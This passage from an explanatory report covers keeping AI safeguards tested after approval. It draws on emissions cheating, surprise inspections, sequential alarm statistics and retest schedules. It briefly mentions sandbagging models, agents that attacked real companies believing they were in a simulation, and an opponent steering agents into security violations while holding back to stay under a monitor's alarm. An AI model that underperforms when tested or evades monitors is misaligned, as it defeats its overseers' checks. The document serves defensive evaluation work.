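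The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* also requires yearly checks on vehicles already on the market. As adopted, it requires at least one test per 40,000 new registrations and at least five tests in each country. A country that registers three million vehicles a year must therefore run at least 75 tests, of which at least 15 must cover emissions. If all 15 pass, that rules out only failure rates above 18%. But cheating software is usually in every car of a model, so testing one car in the right way can reveal it. Authorities can also demand access to the software.

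AI models may respond to signs of a test even if nobody programmed them to. A sandbagging model performs below its ability in the test. A model can also mistake real use for a test, as when Anthropic's agents attacked real companies partly because they believed they were in a simulation. Testers can look for both problems by comparing a model's behaviour in the test with a sample of its behaviour in real use, as the road measurements did for the cars.

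### Announced and unannounced inspections

Inspectors who announce a visit give people time to prepare. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, studied Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Inspectors found problems that impaired food safety or misled consumers in about 16% of unannounced visits and 7% of announced ones. The difference was largest for things a manager can fix quickly, such as work clothing and tidy storage, and smaller for the condition of the building. Dairies did about equally well whether or not the visit was announced. The visits were not assigned at random, so inspectors may have reserved unannounced visits for plants they distrusted.

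*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned 23 hospitals to announced or surprise inspections. It found no significant difference in compliance, which was about 96% in both groups. All the hospitals had a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected an inspection just before it, but the inspectors came to 12 of them about three months early. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of five percentage points, so a difference that large is unlikely. But the results were confidential and could not affect a hospital's accreditation, so the hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare. The trial shows that surprise adds little when nobody gains by looking good, but a company seeking approval for a product usually does gain by it.

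When a test schedule is public and the results matter, conditions can be worse between tests. Some air pollution monitors in the US run only every third or sixth day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air in areas with a six-day schedule was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on average when monitors on a three-day schedule were off. It found no evidence of deliberate manipulation at any particular site.

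The drawback of unannounced tests is that testers cannot get design documents, special access or an expert's help in advance. An AI developer could provide all of these for an announced test, then let the testers repeat part of it later from ordinary accounts on random dates. A large difference between the two results would suggest that customers are getting a weaker safeguard than the one in the announced test.

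### Checking after every trial

Singh shows that even the strictest test, if it ends at approval, cannot limit what an opponent with continuing access does afterwards. The remedy is to keep testing, for example by sending planted attacks through a filter every day and raising an alarm if too many get through.

Repeated testing needs different statistics from a single test. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tester looks at the results once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. If a company runs a separate test each month on a filter that has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Adding each month's data to a running total and testing that lowers the chance, but it stays above 5%. For normally distributed measurements, five evenly spaced looks at a running total give a 14% chance of a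 false alarm, twenty give 25%, and the chance approaches 100% as the looks continue.

With a sequential likelihood-ratio test, the owner can look after every trial. The owner chooses an acceptable failure rate $p_0$, called the reference rate, and a higher rate $p_1$ that would justify an alarm. After $t$ trials with $K$ failures, the likelihood ratio is the probability of those results at the higher rate divided by their probability at the reference rate:

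$$M_t = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K}.$$

The ratio starts at 1, jumps with each failure and falls slightly with each pass. The owner raises an alarm as soon as the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of *ever* raising a false alarm.

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on failures. If the true failure rate is $p_0$, the game is fair, because the average multiplier per trial is

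$$p_0 \cdot \frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_0)\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = 1.$$

If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality states that a gambler who cannot go into debt, and whose game is never better than fair, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. In symbols,

$$P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

The words "for some $t$" mean the owner can check the results as often as they like. The trials need not be independent, as long as each trial's chance of failure, given everything that came before, is at most $p_0$.

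Suppose the reference rate is 1%, the higher rate is 5% and $\alpha$ is 5%, so the alarm threshold is 20. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If failures occur at trials 30, 50, 60 and 75, the ratio changes as follows:

| Failure at trial | Ratio just before | Ratio just after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
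| 75 | 6.7 | 33.4, alarm |

Four failures spread evenly over 100 trials would have raised the ratio to only 12. If the true rate were 5% from the start, the alarm would come after 73 to 112 trials on average.

This alarm can miss a smaller deterioration. The ratio tends to rise only if more than about 2.5% of trials fail, so a filter that fails 2% of the time, twice the acceptable rate, may never set off the alarm. Singh solves this by averaging the ratios for many values of $p_1$.

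A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 trials at the acceptable rate, the ratio is typically so close to zero that a rise to 5% would go unnoticed for about 700 more trials. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy equivalent to resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this change, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the owner chooses the threshold based on how often false alarms are tolerable. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 trials apart on average, and the alarm detects a rise to 5% within about 260 trials on average.

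### Withdrawing approval

Continued testing is useful only if someone can act when a test finds a problem. In the EU, national authorities imposed no penalties on carmakers for breaking the approval rules, even after the scandal, and the Commission took action against three countries that had no system of penalties. The Commission can now suspend or withdraw a model's approval itself. It can also fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. For a model that has sold 100,000 cars, the maximum fine would be €3 billion.

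Singh tested a monitor that could permanently stop AI agents. An opponent who knew the monitor's rule, and could see how close it was to raising an alarm, tried to make the agents violate security rules in runs of 24 simulated tasks. The agents averaged 12 violations per run without the monitor and 3.8 with it. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 runs under attack and none of the 48 runs without an attack.

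The agents also did only 12.2 tasks per run instead of 24, so stopping early accounts for much of the improvement. Violations per task dropped too, from 0.50 to 0.31, perhaps because the opponent held back to avoid an alarm.

An attacker who wants to disrupt a service could set off the alarm on purpose. The owner can limit the damage by withdrawing approval in steps, for example by restricting a model to known customers while engineers investigate. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot do this. Withdrawal also cannot undo harm done before the alarm.

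### Attackers who improve

A safeguard can become easier to break even if nobody changes it. Once an attack method is published, later attackers are saved the work of discovering it, which took AISI's testers hours. Cheaper computing also makes automated attacks less expensive. If the price of computing halved every year, a safeguard that cost at least $14,200 to break would cost as little as $3,550 to break after two years.

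More capable AI models are better at attacking other models. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 pairings of attacker and target language models. An attacker's average success rose almost in proportion to its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company that keeps an old model in service therefore faces more risk each time someone releases a better one, though it may be able to keep up by upgrading. Some older models with heavy safety training resisted attacks better than would be expected from their capability. The study tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters and compared models at one point in time, so it does not show how quickly any safeguard weakens.

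There is very little direct evidence on how long a test result stays valid. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine works by one independent researcher, found that new attacks can reverse the rankings of defences tested against a fixed set of attacks. It also notes that no academic laboratory runs long field studies of changing attacks at scale. A good result can also lose its value suddenly, as Anthropic's did when AISI reported its automated attack in February 2026.

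When a safeguard that passed a test is later broken, it is often hard to tell whether attackers have improved or the test was too easy. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences in 2025, but most had probably been just as weak when published. A developer could separate the two explanations by keeping an unchanged copy of a safeguard and having two teams attack it every few months, the first using only methods known at the time of the original test and the second using any available method. If only the second team does better than the original testers, attackers have improved.

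Such measurements would also help to set a date for the next test. Suppose attackers originally needed $S$ hours, the owner requires at least $S_{\min}$, and the time needed halves every $h$ months. The result then stays good enough for

$$T = h \log_2\frac{S}{S_{\min}} \text{ months}.$$

If the time needed to break a safeguard halves every $h$ months, one that took 100 hours to break and needs to withstand 25 would be due for a retest after a year if $h$ is six, but after four months if $h$ is two. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for $h$, and a new discovery could suddenly make the original result useless.

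### When to test again

The owner can retest a safeguard on fixed dates, after a change to the system, or after news of an attack. The AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessment, but if the owner retests only on fixed dates, system changes and new attacks go untested until the next date.

| Reason for the retest | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Gradual changes that nobody reported, including better attackers | Failures between dates |
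| A change to the system | Faults that an update introduces | New attacks on an unchanged system, and undeclared changes |
| A new attack | Weaknesses to that attack and its variants | Attacks that their inventors keep secret |

With yearly tests, a weakness that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average, even if the next test is sure to find it. Testing every three months would cut this to six weeks but cost four times as much. Finland saves money by inspecting food plants according to risk, and an excellent record can halve the number of visits. Kosola and colleagues provide some support for this policy. They found that only 5% of plants with full marks had a serious problem at the next inspection, compared with 17% of those with minor faults. For a safeguard, a good record is weaker evidence, because a new attack can defeat a filter that has never failed.

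Retesting after every change takes the most testers' time if each retest is a full one. If a developer updates a filter weekly and each red-team exercise takes four weeks of testers' time, full retests would take about 200 weeks of that time a year. The developer could instead run a full exercise every three months, which would take 16 weeks of testers' time a year, and use automatic checks after each update to replay old attacks and measure the refusal rate. The automatic checks would miss new attacks that work on a recent update, and these could go unnoticed until the next full exercise, up to three months later.

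Developers can also object that retesting slows repairs, and the Volkswagen case supports them. US regulators approved the first modification to the cars in January 2017, nearly 16 months after the violation notice, and were still approving others in July 2018. Many of the cars could stay on the road in the meantime. But checking Volkswagen's proposed modifications also let the regulators reject one in September 2017.

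A leaking filter is more urgent, because an attacker who knows a working jailbreak can use it every day until the developer fixes it. If every repair had to wait for a four-week test, the test would probably do more harm than good. The developer should be free to release an urgent repair after replaying the old attacks, as long as it keeps the previous version ready and completes the full test by a fixed date. Changes that make a filter cheaper to run or less strict can wait for the full test, because delaying them doesn't leave a known vulnerability unfixed.
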